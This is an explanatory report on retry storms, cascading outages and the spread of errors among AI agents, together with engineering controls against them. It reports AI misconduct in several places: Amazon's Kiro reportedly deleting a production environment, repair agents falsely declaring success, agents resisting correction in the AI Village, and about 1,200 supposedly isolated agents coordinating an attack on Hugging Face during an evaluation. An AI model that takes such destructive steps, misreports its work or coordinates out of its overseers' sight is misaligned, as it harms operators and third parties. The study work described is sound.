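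GitHub measured the number of commits but doesn't report how many came from agents. Its explanation may well be correct, since the company can see its own traffic, but outsiders can't check it. The commit count also understates the work involved. GitHub says one pull request, a proposal to merge code changes, can involve file storage, search, permissions, notifications and several databases.

On 17 August, traffic reached a new peak, and a component in one of GitHub's data centres failed to scale with it. The overload spread to the load balancers and disrupted logins across the site. Most services recovered in about three hours, but the service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took more than four hours longer.

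Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) reproduces GitHub's explanation for the delay. Slow replies had set off a hidden retry bug in the code editor VS Code. Requests to the token service rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 per second to 70,000–100,000. Engineers reduced retries elsewhere in the system, blocked token requests, and then let traffic back in gradually. The editor's ordinary code, rather than a model's decision to retry, caused this retry storm in a service that supports AI tools.

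Ordinary code also caused a retry problem on 6 August. In its availability report for that month, GitHub (2026) explains that a routine software update briefly reduced the capacity of services that were already near their limits. As the services recovered, a bug sent cancelled jobs to the machines that run automated tasks. The machines kept retrying these jobs instead of picking up valid ones, creating what GitHub calls a "self-amplifying backlog". The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. On 26 August the same automation service overloaded a shared database. GitHub attributes this to infrastructure that had not kept up with growth.

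Several other incidents involved rate limits on agents:

- On 9 February, a surge of traffic to the coding agent exceeded an internal limit, and 154,000 users saw failed requests, according to GitHub's *Degraded performance for Copilot Coding Agent* (2026).
- The next day, about half of the VS Code users who had chosen Claude Opus 4.6 had agent turns fail. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) blames rate limits set below actual demand.
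- On 9 April, an internal service exceeded its limit, and about 84% of attempts to start an agent session failed. GitHub (2026) explains that a caching bug kept the limit in force after it should have ended, so the failures returned in waves.
- On 19 May, a new feature made too many calls to a shared component, and at worst about 13% of Copilot requests failed. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) gives no sign that retries were involved.

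GitHub fixed both February incidents by adjusting its limits, which suggests that it had underestimated agent traffic and still had spare capacity. Agents don't cause every overload. GitHub thinks a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, probably caused a search outage on 27 April.

These reports all come from one company, so they are weak evidence about package registries (which distribute shared code) and model providers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one internal platform. This figure does not show whether the agents caused any harm.

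### Agents that deploy and repair systems

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, reportedly stopped working for 13 hours in a region in mainland China. The *Financial Times* linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the information came from four unnamed people and that AWS has not published its internal report.

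Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company says no other service was affected and no customers asked about the interruption. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. It called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson said in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before it acts.

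Both accounts may be partly right. Incorrect permissions would explain how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it took such a drastic step. Amazon's reply doesn't describe what Kiro did, and without the internal report, nobody outside the company can judge whether an engineer with the same permissions would have done the same. Neither account mentions retries or a failure that spread to other services, so the incident is better evidence about what permissions agents should have than about cascading failure.

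In the ITBench study of agents as repairers, Sebin and colleagues found that wrongly judging whether the work had succeeded was the strongest predictor of failure across all three models. Agents often declared success without checking the state of the system. Gemini-3-Flash frequently identified the right signals but stopped before confirming them.

This weakness could be serious in a metastable failure. During the AWS outage of October 2025, an agent that repaired DynamoDB's DNS record and then stopped would have left EC2's lease manager overloaded. ITBench did not test this situation, so the danger is an inference from how the agents behaved on other faults.

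### Do agents make overload worse?

The best-supported concern is the volume of traffic that agents generate. If GitHub's explanation of its growth is right, agents have used up spare capacity faster than GitHub could add it. Loop gain rises as a service approaches its capacity, which makes every feedback loop more dangerous. Agents can therefore make retry storms more likely even if they never retry a request themselves.

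Agents may also produce call patterns that nobody planned for. A person usually makes one change and looks at the result, whereas an agent can call several tools at once and work through the night. A new model or feature can change the mix of requests within a day. The GitHub incidents in February and May are consistent with this, although GitHub's notices don't describe the pattern of calls in detail.

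Automated repair could create new feedback loops. *Preventing Retry Storms in AI-Assisted Microservices* (ACM, 2026), the notice for a talk by the engineer Sibasis Padhi, warns that AI systems may each respond to a problem as designed but together overload a shared service. It gives no data on how often this happens. The automatic failover at AWS behaved similarly without any AI.

But agents are also slow, and agents that wait for each answer before making another call make fewer calls when a service slows down. Suppose 10,000 agents each make one call at a time, and the model takes 5 seconds to choose the next one. If the service answers in 0.1 seconds, each agent makes a call every 5.1 seconds, so the service receives about 2,000 calls per second. If the service takes 10 seconds to answer, each agent makes a call every 15 seconds, and the load falls to about 670 calls per second. But new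 agent tasks can keep arriving, as new visitors to a website do, so the benefit depends on limiting how many agents run at once.

A slow model limits its own retries but not those of the software underneath it, and these hidden retries can cancel out the benefit. Suppose the service rejects every call after 0.1 seconds, and the client library and tool wrapper together make nine attempts with no delay between them. Each agent then sends nine calls every 5.9 seconds, and the service receives about 15,000 calls per second, nearly eight times the normal load.

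Cost limits help in a similar way. Each failed attempt by a model makes the next one more expensive, so an owner with a fixed budget will eventually stop the agent. But Hou and colleagues found projects with no effective limit, and an owner may set a budget that pays for far more retries than an overloaded service can tolerate.

A model can also read an error message and act on it. If a service replies that it will be down for an hour, an agent can do other work or report the problem, while a simple retry loop would keep retrying. Li's results show that frontier models often check before repeating an action. But those results measure duplicate actions, not load, and checking adds requests. If 1,000 writes fail and every agent checks what happened, the service receives 1,000 extra reads before any agent retries.

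The public reports don't show whether the model's judgement prevents more requests than it adds. Operators could find out by labelling each request with the layer that sent it and comparing each layer's total during an outage.

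## How errors and actions spread among AI agents

AI agents can pass on mistakes as well as requests. Suppose a planning agent writes that a company's customer records have moved to a new server, when the move is due next month. A second agent writes a program that reads from the new server. A third tests the program on sample data and reports that it works, and a fourth tells the manager that the program is ready to use. The program will find no customer records, even though every service answered quickly and without errors.

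When a false statement spreads among agents, the cascade is one of content rather than load. Overload causes slow answers and timeouts, but a false statement can travel in messages that arrive on time. Circuit breakers and backoff respond to failed requests, so they don't stop it. Every agent that reads the statement receives all of it, whereas servers that share a load each take only part. A false statement in a shared file also stays there until somebody corrects it, while a queue empties once the servers catch up.

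### A simple model of inherited errors

Suppose agents work in a chain, each passing its result to the next. An agent that receives a correct result introduces an error with probability e, and an agent that receives a wrong result corrects it with probability c. If p_n is the chance that the result is wrong after n agents, then

p_(n+1) = (1 − c)p_n + e(1 − p_n)

The first term covers inherited errors that survive, and the second covers new ones. If the chain starts from correct information, the solution is

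p_n = e/(e + c) × (1 − (1 − e − c)^n)

If each agent has a 5% chance of introducing an error (e = 0.05) and none corrects the errors it inherits, 40% of ten-agent chains end in error (1 − 0.95^10). If each agent has a 30% chance of correcting an inherited error (c = 0.3), the error rate levels off near 14% as the chain grows (0.05/0.35). Even if every agent corrected every inherited error, about 5% of chains would still end in error, because no agent checks the last one's work.

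The same agents can raise or lower the error rate, depending on how often the first agent is wrong. If the first agent is wrong 5% of the time, later agents with these rates raise the error rate towards 14%. But if the first agent has a harder task and is wrong 40% of the time, the second agent lowers the error rate to 31% and the third lowers it to 25%.

### Agents with the same blind spots

In the model, each agent's chance of catching an error does not depend on whether earlier agents missed it. This assumption may not hold if all the agents use the same language model, because they are likely to miss the same errors.

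Suppose agents working in a chain make two kinds of error equally often. Every agent corrects one kind 60% of the time and never notices the other. Each agent then corrects 30% of new errors on average, but the unnoticed kind builds up along the chain.

| Agents in the chain | Wrong with no correction | Wrong if agents correct 30% of all errors | Wrong if agents correct 30% on average but share a blind spot |
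|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 11% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% | 15% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% | 42% |
| 50 | 92% | 14% | 73% |

The blind spot makes almost no difference with three agents but triples the error rate with 20, so a test on a small team could miss the problem.

Voting has the same weakness. If three agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single agent.

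*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Since the study compared different models, using a mixture of models would probably remove only some of the shared errors. But two agents with the same model can make different mistakes. A reviewer with different instructions, or access to the original documents, may notice something the writer missed.

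### A false notice in six agent frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teams of three or four agents and tracked how it spread. They used six frameworks, which are software packages for building such teams. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange the agents in a chain. CrewAI and LangGraph connect worker agents to a central manager. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read a shared conversation.

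The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions. They then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it. The notice reached every agent in five of the frameworks and an average of 89% of agents in LangChain. Including a reviewer in some teams didn't reliably stop it from spreading.

Agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions, so this experiment probably overstates how easily an agent's own mistakes spread. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim into an ordinary message instead. The claim rarely reached the final result, although it did in 47% of MetaGPT's runs on maths problems. When the researchers disguised it as a legitimate instruction, it succeeded far more often in every framework. An agent's own mistake might also spread further if it sounds authoritative, but the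 researchers didn't test this.

Xie and colleagues also built a model that works for any pattern of communication, not just a chain. In each round, an agent that holds the error passes it to a given reader with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. While only a few agents hold the error, their number is multiplied in each round by about

(1 − δ) + βρ

Here ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the communication pattern feeds back on itself. If n agents all read one another's messages, ρ is n − 1. The whole expression is a loop gain, so the error spreads if βρ is larger than δ.

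The researchers estimated β and δ by following a meaningless code word through teams of five agents for five rounds. When all five read one another, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025, which gives a loop gain of about 2.5. The model's curves matched the measurements closely, but each curve was fitted to only four points by adjusting two values. The agents had no reason to reject a code word, so the low δ is weak evidence of how often they would correct a real error.

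The rule can also mislead. In a one-way chain, no message ever returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the loop gain is below 1. Yet the code word reached 92% of the agents in the researchers' own chain. An error can travel the length of a chain without feedback, although it needs feedback to keep growing. Xie and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic rather than a reliable predictor.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct as later work builds on them. This is plausible, but their measurement doesn't establish it. They counted how many rounds contained the error before somebody intervened, and found 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2 and 3.9 at step 6. Later interventions would raise this count even if every correction worked immediately.

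### Chains that reduced unsupported claims

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied the agents' own mistakes. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. Software split the answers into separate claims and scored them from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language model's judgement.

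In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. This fits the simple model, in which later agents reduce errors if the first result is poor enough.

However, a separate measure of factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. About 15% of the changes to claims as they passed from one agent to the next were deletions or "overcorrections", which include damage to claims that had been true. An answer can therefore have fewer unsupported claims partly because it contains less information. A single agent that could look up documents had a worse score for unsupported claims, 0.352, but better accuracy, 0.815.

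The published averages also imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third, so the improvement might come from the change of model rather than from repeated checking. When a further test varied the order, chains ending with Llama scored between 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 scored between 0.326 and 0.338. But even 0.338 is better than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it wrote first, so reading earlier answers seems to help as well. The main chains had at most three agents, so they can't show whether the score would eventually level off.

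### Predicting how far an error will spread

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, used the behaviour of each agent to try to predict how an error would spread. They ran the same question with and without a planted error and measured how much the error changed what each agent read and wrote. Their method, REPA, uses these measurements to estimate how strongly each agent passes an error on, then combines the estimates along the routes between agents.

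In the simplest case, if one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, 40% of the original error remains. If the second agent also reads the faulty source directly, REPA adds that contribution. The full method uses matrices instead of single percentages because one kind of error can cause another. For example, a false fact might lead an agent to give an irrelevant answer.

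The main test used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It covered three Qwen models and six ways of arranging the agents. REPA's predictions of which conditions would spread errors most had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measurements, where 1 is a perfect match. A direct regression, which predicts the final error from the original one without modelling the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

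Part of this gap may arise because REPA uses the place where the error entered the system, while the regression does not. The regression fitted a single relationship to errors given to every agent and errors given to only one, although the two have very different effects. Separate regressions for the two kinds of error would have been a fairer comparison.

REPA was also much better at ranking conditions than at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on measures that run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. An engineer could use it to choose which arrangement to examine first, but not to estimate how much damage an error would do.

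The researchers then tried REPA on ErrPropBench-10, their collection of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas. The correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For questions about DNA, REPA ranked the conditions well and its average error was 0.02. For photosynthesis, the ranking was nearly as good, but the average error was 0.39.

A language model measured the changes in the agents' text. In the prediction tests, its input included information about the planted error, which could have influenced its scores despite an instruction not to treat this information as evidence. All the agents used models from one family, so it is unclear how well the method would work with other families.

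### Arrangements that amplify or reduce errors

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on how many agents received the original error. When every agent that read the shared input received the same false fact, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others could still work from the correct text. A faulty document that all the agents use is therefore a shared dependency, even if the service that supplies it is healthy.

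Using a more capable model didn't remove this weakness. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when every agent received a planted error.

Giving every agent access to every message can make an error more harmful. With one of the smaller models, accuracy in such a team fell from 38% to 8% when the shared input was wrong. The same model's accuracy fell only from 34% to 28% when agents gave one another feedback over a fixed number of rounds. Feedback can apparently help agents correct an error as well as repeat it.

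A team with a manager is vulnerable mainly to the manager's mistakes. Xie and colleagues' false notice reached every agent when they gave it to the manager, but an average of only 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI when they gave it to a worker. One agent is 25% of a four-agent team, so these averages suggest that the worker given the notice often didn't use it.

The order of the agents also matters. In the chains Jamshidi and colleagues studied, putting the model that made the fewest unsupported claims last gave the best score on that measure. This fits the simple model, in which nothing checks the last agent's new errors.

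### Three risk factors for cascading failures

Reid and colleagues call it a "cascading reliability failure" when one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid input. They identify three conditions that make these failures more likely.

One reason errors spread among AI agents is that the agents hand over work in ordinary language. A sentence can leave out an important detail and still read well. In the report's example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but doesn't mention the departure airport, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is leaving from head office. A form with an empty box for the airport would have revealed the omission.

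The report cites a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. It also cites GitHub engineers who blamed missing structure rather than weak models. Both sources support the concern about communication, but as the report describes them, neither compares forms with free text on the same task. A form would also still accept a wrong date in the right format.

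Another risk factor is using the same model for many agents. The main evidence is Kim and colleagues' finding that models often agree on wrong answers. The models in that study answered questions separately, so the finding doesn't directly measure how often one agent overlooks another's mistake.

The remaining risk factor is the lack of a check on the whole task. Each agent may do its own part correctly while nobody compares the final result with what the user asked for. The most relevant evidence in this report is Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the start was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In the simple model, this would mean a low c. The study doesn't show how much a final check would have helped.

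The report also discusses conformity bias, the tendency of models to change their answers to match the majority. This can create a feedback loop, since each agent that adopts a false answer makes the majority larger. The report also describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. The agents accepted a fabrication as fact and then resisted correction. Using a mixture of models was evidently not enough to prevent this.

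These failures may still be uncommon in ordinary businesses. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Customer-facing systems that did use several agents often ran only one at a time and gave it the whole original request. The main exception was coding tools that divide a job among several agents.

### Coordination among about 1,200 agents

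Agents can spread actions as well as statements. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an OpenAI evaluation the month before. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

These figures show that agents can communicate and act together in large numbers even when their operators expect them to work separately. A single incident is not enough to establish how often this happens.

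The totals also don't show how participation spread. Some agents may have joined because of messages from others, as in the model by Xie and colleagues. Others may have decided to join independently because they had similar tasks or the same underlying model, much as clients retry together after a common event. The order of events would help separate these explanations, since an agent that took part before reading about the attack can't have learned of it from the messages. But an agent that read about it first might have joined anyway, so the best test would be to compare agents that received messages with similar agents that didn't.

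Operators could stop agents from recruiting one another by cutting off communication, but that wouldn't stop hundreds of them from independently making the same choice. Actions are also harder to correct than statements. A later agent can remove a false sentence from a report, but it can't undo an attack on another company.

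## Controls that slow or break the loops

Each control works only on particular loops. Cutting off communication between agents would stop one loop but leave others running, and limiting retries doesn't help a cache that can't refill. Engineers therefore combine controls in the programs that make calls, in the servers that answer them, and between systems.

### Retry limits at the caller

Programmers can stop retries from multiplying by allowing them at only one layer, but Google and Amazon choose different layers. At Google, only the layer directly above the overloaded service retries. If it gives up, it returns an error meaning "overloaded; don't retry", and the layers above pass on the error or a simpler answer. In its 2022 guidance, AWS suggests that services low in the stack retry once at most and leave other retries to services higher up. The Amazon Builders' Library acknowledges that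 retrying at the top can waste work that lower layers have already done. Google's rule avoids this, but retries will multiply again if even one layer treats the special error as an ordinary failure.

A retry budget caps retries as a share of a client's traffic. Google allows three attempts per request and adds a 10% budget for each client. Suppose clients send 1,000 new requests per second and every call fails. Three attempts each would produce 3,000 requests per second, but a budget of 10% of new requests caps the total at 1,100. Conference slides from USENIX define the 10% as a share of all outgoing requests, which raises the cap slightly to 1,000/0.9 = 1,111. Budgets also limit how much retries multiply across layers. Three layers with 10% budgets can multiply the load on a database by at most 1.1^3 = 1.33, compared with 64 in Google's earlier example.

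A cap on retries lets more requests fail during short faults that retries could have hidden. If clients send 1,000 requests per second and 30% of calls fail at random, 300 requests fail each second and clients can retry only 100 of them. About 230 per second still fail, compared with 27 if clients could try each request up to three times.

A token bucket limits retries according to how many calls succeed. Each retry uses up a token, and each successful call adds a fraction of one, say 0.1, until the bucket is full. At that rate, successful calls replace all the tokens that retries use as long as fewer than about 9% of calls fail. Amazon may take more tokens for a retry after a timeout than after other errors, because a timeout is more likely to mean overload.

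The table compares these rules at 1,000 new requests per second, with up to three attempts per request. It also includes a circuit breaker that opens when half of all calls fail.

| Extra rule | Requests per second if 5% of calls fail | Requests per second if all calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 3,000 |
| Budget of 10% of new requests | 1,053 | 1,100 |
| Token bucket | 1,053 | 1,000 once the bucket is empty |
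| Circuit breaker | 1,053 | A few test calls once it opens |

Token buckets work less well when many clients each send little traffic. When Brooker divided the same simulated traffic among more clients, the buckets emptied too slowly and clients retried almost as if they had no limit. If 10,000 short-lived programs each start with ten tokens, they can send 100,000 retries before the limit takes effect. Sharing one bucket would solve this, but the clients would then need a way to find and contact one another.

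### Google's client throttling formula

Google's client throttling also holds back new requests. Each client counts the requests that its application tried to make in the last two minutes and the number that the backend accepted. The client then rejects each new request itself with probability

max(0, (requests − K × accepts)/(requests + 1))

Google usually sets K to 2, so clients reject no requests themselves while the backend accepts at least half of them. When the backend accepts less than half, clients send it about K times as many requests as it accepts. For example, if applications try to make 5,000 requests per second and the backend can accept only 1,000, clients with K = 2 reject 60% themselves and send 2,000, of which the backend rejects 1,000. With K = 1.1, they send 1,100 and the backend rejects only 100.

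A lower K wastes less of the backend's capacity but slows recovery, because clients can increase their traffic only as their count of accepted requests grows. If the backend in this example suddenly became able to accept every request, the formula implies that traffic would return to normal in about a minute and a half with K = 2 and about 16 minutes with K = 1.1.

The 1 in the denominator keeps clients from stopping requests altogether. If the backend rejects everything, each client still sends about one request every two minutes, which is enough to detect a recovery. Google reports that the method works well in practice but gives no measurements. The method may not suit clients that call only occasionally, because they have too little recent history.

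### Circuit breakers and partial faults

A circuit breaker is normally closed and lets calls through. When errors or delays exceed a threshold, it opens and blocks all calls, which takes load off the failing service and keeps the caller's threads from being tied up by calls that will only time out. After a wait, it becomes half-open and lets a few calls through, then closes if they succeed or opens again if they fail.

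A circuit breaker can turn a partial fault into a full one. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) gives the example of a database split into three parts by the first letter of each record, in which a crowd of users named Aaron overloads the part for A to H. Suppose each part normally receives a third of the traffic and the overloaded one rejects everything. A breaker that opens at a 30% failure rate then blocks requests for I to Z as well, raising the failure rate from 33% to 100%, while a breaker with a 50% threshold stays closed and does nothing.

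Amazon's reply is to use smaller circuit breakers, one for each part of a service that can fail separately. Callers then have to know how the service is divided, and Brooker thinks they mostly shouldn't. Each smaller breaker also has data from fewer calls, and in his simulations breakers opened too early when each client made few calls.

A breaker can instead block only retries. This can't make a partial fault worse than it would be with no retries, but it doesn't help if first attempts alone overload the service. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends token buckets over breakers because a breaker's sudden switch between two modes is hard to test and can lengthen recovery.

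### Whether backoff only postpones load

Waiting longer between retries doesn't reduce the total load if new users keep arriving. Suppose 1,000 new users per second send a request to a service that is down, and each client waits 10 seconds before its first retry, 20 before its second and 40 before its third. After 70 seconds the service receives 4,000 requests per second, the same as if the clients retried immediately.

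The delayed retries also form a hidden queue that may slow recovery (Brooker, 2022, *What is Backoff For?*). In this example, 70,000 requests are waiting to retry at any moment, so the service still receives 4,000 requests per second when it first comes back.

Backoff reduces load when a few clients each send one request at a time. But even one program can behave like an unlimited number of clients if it starts a new thread for every call. For long overloads, Brooker recommends combining backoff and jitter with a rule that reduces retries, such as a token bucket.

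### RetryGuard

RetryGuard, a tool by Tavori and colleagues, treats brief faults and lasting overload differently. It monitors how often a service rejects requests, or how long the service takes to answer. If the rejection rate stays above a threshold for long enough, RetryGuard turns off retries to that service but lets first attempts through. It turns retries back on once the rate has stayed low for long enough. In the researchers' model, retries are rare just below full capacity and rise steeply just above it, so the exact threshold shouldn't matter much.

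In an experiment on AWS, RetryGuard reduced both retries and resource costs. Resources cost 10.29 times as much with AWS's oldest retry setting as with RetryGuard, and 1.67 times as much with the adaptive setting.

RetryGuard was also tested on Bookinfo, a sample application with four services. One of them, Reviews, was set to add capacity more slowly than the others. RetryGuard turned off retries once the share of rejected requests had stayed above 20% for 30 seconds, and later restored them gradually.

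| | Default retries | RetryGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Peak number of service copies | 616 | 209 |
| Requests rejected | 5% | 4% |
| Average response time | 5.17 s | 4.02 s |

RetryGuard turned off retries only for Reviews, so the other services kept their protection against brief faults. Running every service without retries also gave a 4% rejection rate, so this experiment doesn't show how much that protection helped.

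RetryGuard can also react too quickly. In the AWS setup, faster settings removed more than 90% of the unnecessary retries under light overload, but they raised the rejection rate at normal load from 1.0% to 5.3%.

The rule might repeatedly turn retries off and on during a mild overload. Suppose demand is 10% above capacity and clients make up to five attempts. The researchers' formula gives a rejection rate of 62% with retries on and 9% with them off. If the threshold is 20%, turning retries off brings the rejection rate below it, so the rule turns them back on and the rate rises again. Restoring retries gradually should make these swings smaller.

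### Rejecting work at the server

Short queues break the loop between waiting and retrying, because clients receive an answer or a rejection before they time out. For steady traffic, Google recommends a queue no longer than half the number of threads. If each request takes 0.1 seconds, the last one in such a queue finishes after 0.15 seconds. Gmail often uses no queue and instead sends excess requests to another server. However, a short queue rejects bursts that the server could have handled a moment later. A server can also answer the newest requests first, since those users are most likely to still be waiting, but the oldest requests may then never get an answer.

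Load shedding works best when the server rejects the least important requests first. Google does this by giving each request one of four levels of importance. Yanacek ranks the load balancer's health checks above all other requests, because a server that fails to answer them stops receiving traffic. He also ranks requests that finish a task above those that start one. In October 2025, AWS held back some of Lambda's background work to leave capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer.

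A server that sheds load still does some work for each request it rejects. If it can answer 1,000 requests per second and a rejection takes a tenth as much work as an answer, it can answer about 889 per second when 2,000 arrive and 556 when 5,000 arrive. At 10,000, rejections use all of its capacity. Load shedding therefore needs to be combined with caller-side limits on how many requests are sent.

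Load shedding can also prevent automatic scaling from responding to an overload. If new servers start when processor use reaches 70% and load shedding begins at about the same level, the rejections may keep processor use below that threshold. Yanacek also warns that fast rejections can make the median response time look excellent while successful responses are slow.

Deadlines let servers discard requests that clients have abandoned, provided each service passes on the time remaining. In Google's example, a request starts with a 30-second deadline. The first server uses 7 seconds and passes on 23, and the next uses 4 and passes on 19. If a server set a new 20-second limit instead, the services below it could keep working on a request the client had already abandoned.

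A deadline expressed as a time of day is unreliable if two machines' clocks differ. A countdown avoids this problem, but it starts only when the server reads the request, which may already have waited too long in a network buffer. In Yanacek's experience, enforcing imperfect deadlines is still better than having none.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose serving original requests before retries, which prevents old copies from delaying new work. Google's servers treat both alike, because a rejected request can often find a free server on its next attempt. Google's clients do include the number of earlier attempts in each request. Many retries at one server suggest that other servers are overloaded too, and the server can then signal clients to stop retrying. Serving originals first could also conflict with Yanacek's rule, by delaying a retry that would finish a nearly completed task.

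### Limits between systems

Engineers can divide a service into isolated cells, as AWS does with Kinesis, so that a fault reaches fewer customers. If ten cells share the customers equally, an overload in one directly affects 10% of them. But each cell needs its own spare capacity, which makes cells more expensive than one large pool.

Staged configuration changes reach one cell or region at a time, which stops a faulty setting from disabling every copy of a service at once. They help only if the fault becomes visible before the next stage. At OpenAI, cached DNS answers hid a fault for about 20 minutes, so ten-minute stages would have been too short. Emergency settings that every server monitors let engineers turn off a faulty feature quickly, but Google warns that they can also make all the servers fail together.

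Some Amazon systems avoid sudden changes in load by doing the same amount of work all the time. Servers fetch their complete settings every few seconds, even if nothing has changed. Distributing a thousand changes takes no more work than distributing one, so an outage doesn't leave a backlog of updates. The drawback is unnecessary work when few settings change.

Limiting how much capacity automation may remove breaks the loop in which each removal overloads the remaining servers. Suppose ten servers run at 60% of capacity and health checks wrongly fail five of them. If the software removes all five, the load on the other five rises to 120% of their capacity. If it may remove only three, the remaining seven run at 86%. But if the five servers really are broken, the limit leaves two of them in use, and about 29% of requests go to a broken server.

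AWS announced a limit of this kind for each Network Load Balancer after the outage of October 2025, without saying how much capacity failover may still remove. It also promised these changes:

- EC2's data-propagation systems will limit incoming work according to the length of the waiting queue.
- A new set of tests will exercise the lease manager's recovery.
- DynamoDB's DNS automation, which AWS had turned off worldwide, will return only after engineers have fixed the conflict between Enactors and added protection against incorrect plans.

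Limiting traffic in only one place may move the overload elsewhere. Microsoft's *Design throttling to improve resilience* warns of this in applications that limit traffic only at the entrance.

### Limits for AI agents

AWS has also published guidance for agents. It describes recommended practice and reports no tests of whether the practice works.

AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends that agents retry temporary errors, such as a busy model, but not permanent ones, such as a missing permission. This prevents retries that can never succeed, but errors can be misclassified. For example, an agent that has just created an account may be told that the account doesn't exist because the new record hasn't reached every server yet. That error looks permanent, but a later retry could succeed.

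Idempotency keys, which made duplicate actions much rarer in Li's tests, work only if the agent reuses the same key. The orchestrator could create the key and store it with the task, so the model can't change it.

A limit on steps or spending stops an endless loop in one run, but it doesn't protect services shared by many agents. If 10,000 agents each make ten failed tool calls, and each call sends nine requests, the service receives 900,000 requests even though no agent has exceeded its limit. AWS therefore recommends a second retry budget that all the runs share. A fast database keeps the count, and agents stop retrying when the total reaches the shared limit.

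That database becomes a shared dependency, and AWS's suggestions include DynamoDB, which failed in October 2025. The agents' software needs a rule for when it can't read the budget. Blocking retries while allowing first attempts seems safest, since it keeps the load close to normal.

AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends circuit breakers, which automatically stop calls to a failing tool. In its example, the circuit breaker blocks a tool after a 50% error rate over 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, then tests it again after 30 seconds. AWS calls circuit breakers the most effective control against cascading failure but offers no evidence. Brooker's objection about partial faults also applies to these circuit breakers.

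When a cutoff blocks a tool, the agent switches to a backup and eventually asks a person for help. If thousands of agents do this at once, they may overload both the backup and the people. One person spending a minute on each of 10,000 requests would need about a week without a break. Grouping requests that have the same cause would avoid most of that work.

Independent checks on messages can catch false statements, especially if the checker compares each message with the original records. If 40% of chains end in error and a final check catches, say, 80% of those errors, 8% of chains remain wrong. A check can also start a new loop if it keeps returning work to an agent that repeats the same mistake, so these rejections should count towards the agent's retry limit.

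Human approval is most useful for changes that are large or hard to reverse, such as deleting an environment. It slows the agent down enough for someone to notice a mistake. But it also delays repairs during an outage, and people who approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. A team could let agents make small, reversible changes on their own and require approval when a change affects more than a set number of machines.

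### When a control keeps the overload going

A control responds to failure, so it can become part of the loop it is meant to break, as AWS's health checks did in October 2025. Google describes load balancers that avoid any server that has recently returned errors. When an overload causes those errors, the remaining servers receive more traffic and return errors too. A circuit breaker can also overload a service if it restores full traffic after a few successful test calls, before the service is ready.

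Engineers can check whether a control might make a failure worse by asking what it does as conditions deteriorate. A token bucket permits fewer retries when fewer calls succeed, so it reduces the load. Health checks remove more servers when more checks fail, which reduces capacity, so they need a limit on how many servers they can remove.

Even a control that reduces load can cause swings if it acts too abruptly, which is a reason to restore traffic gradually. Google advises keeping these controls simple, setting alarms for when they activate, and giving engineers a quick way to turn them off. It also suggests regularly running a few servers near overload, because code that rarely runs often doesn't work.

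### Rehearsing recovery

When EC2's lease manager became overloaded in October 2025, AWS had no procedure for recovering it. Engineers spent 109 minutes diagnosing the problem and trying other remedies before they began the steps that worked, and recovery then took 74 minutes. A rehearsed procedure would probably have let them begin those steps sooner, although they would still have had to recognise the problem.

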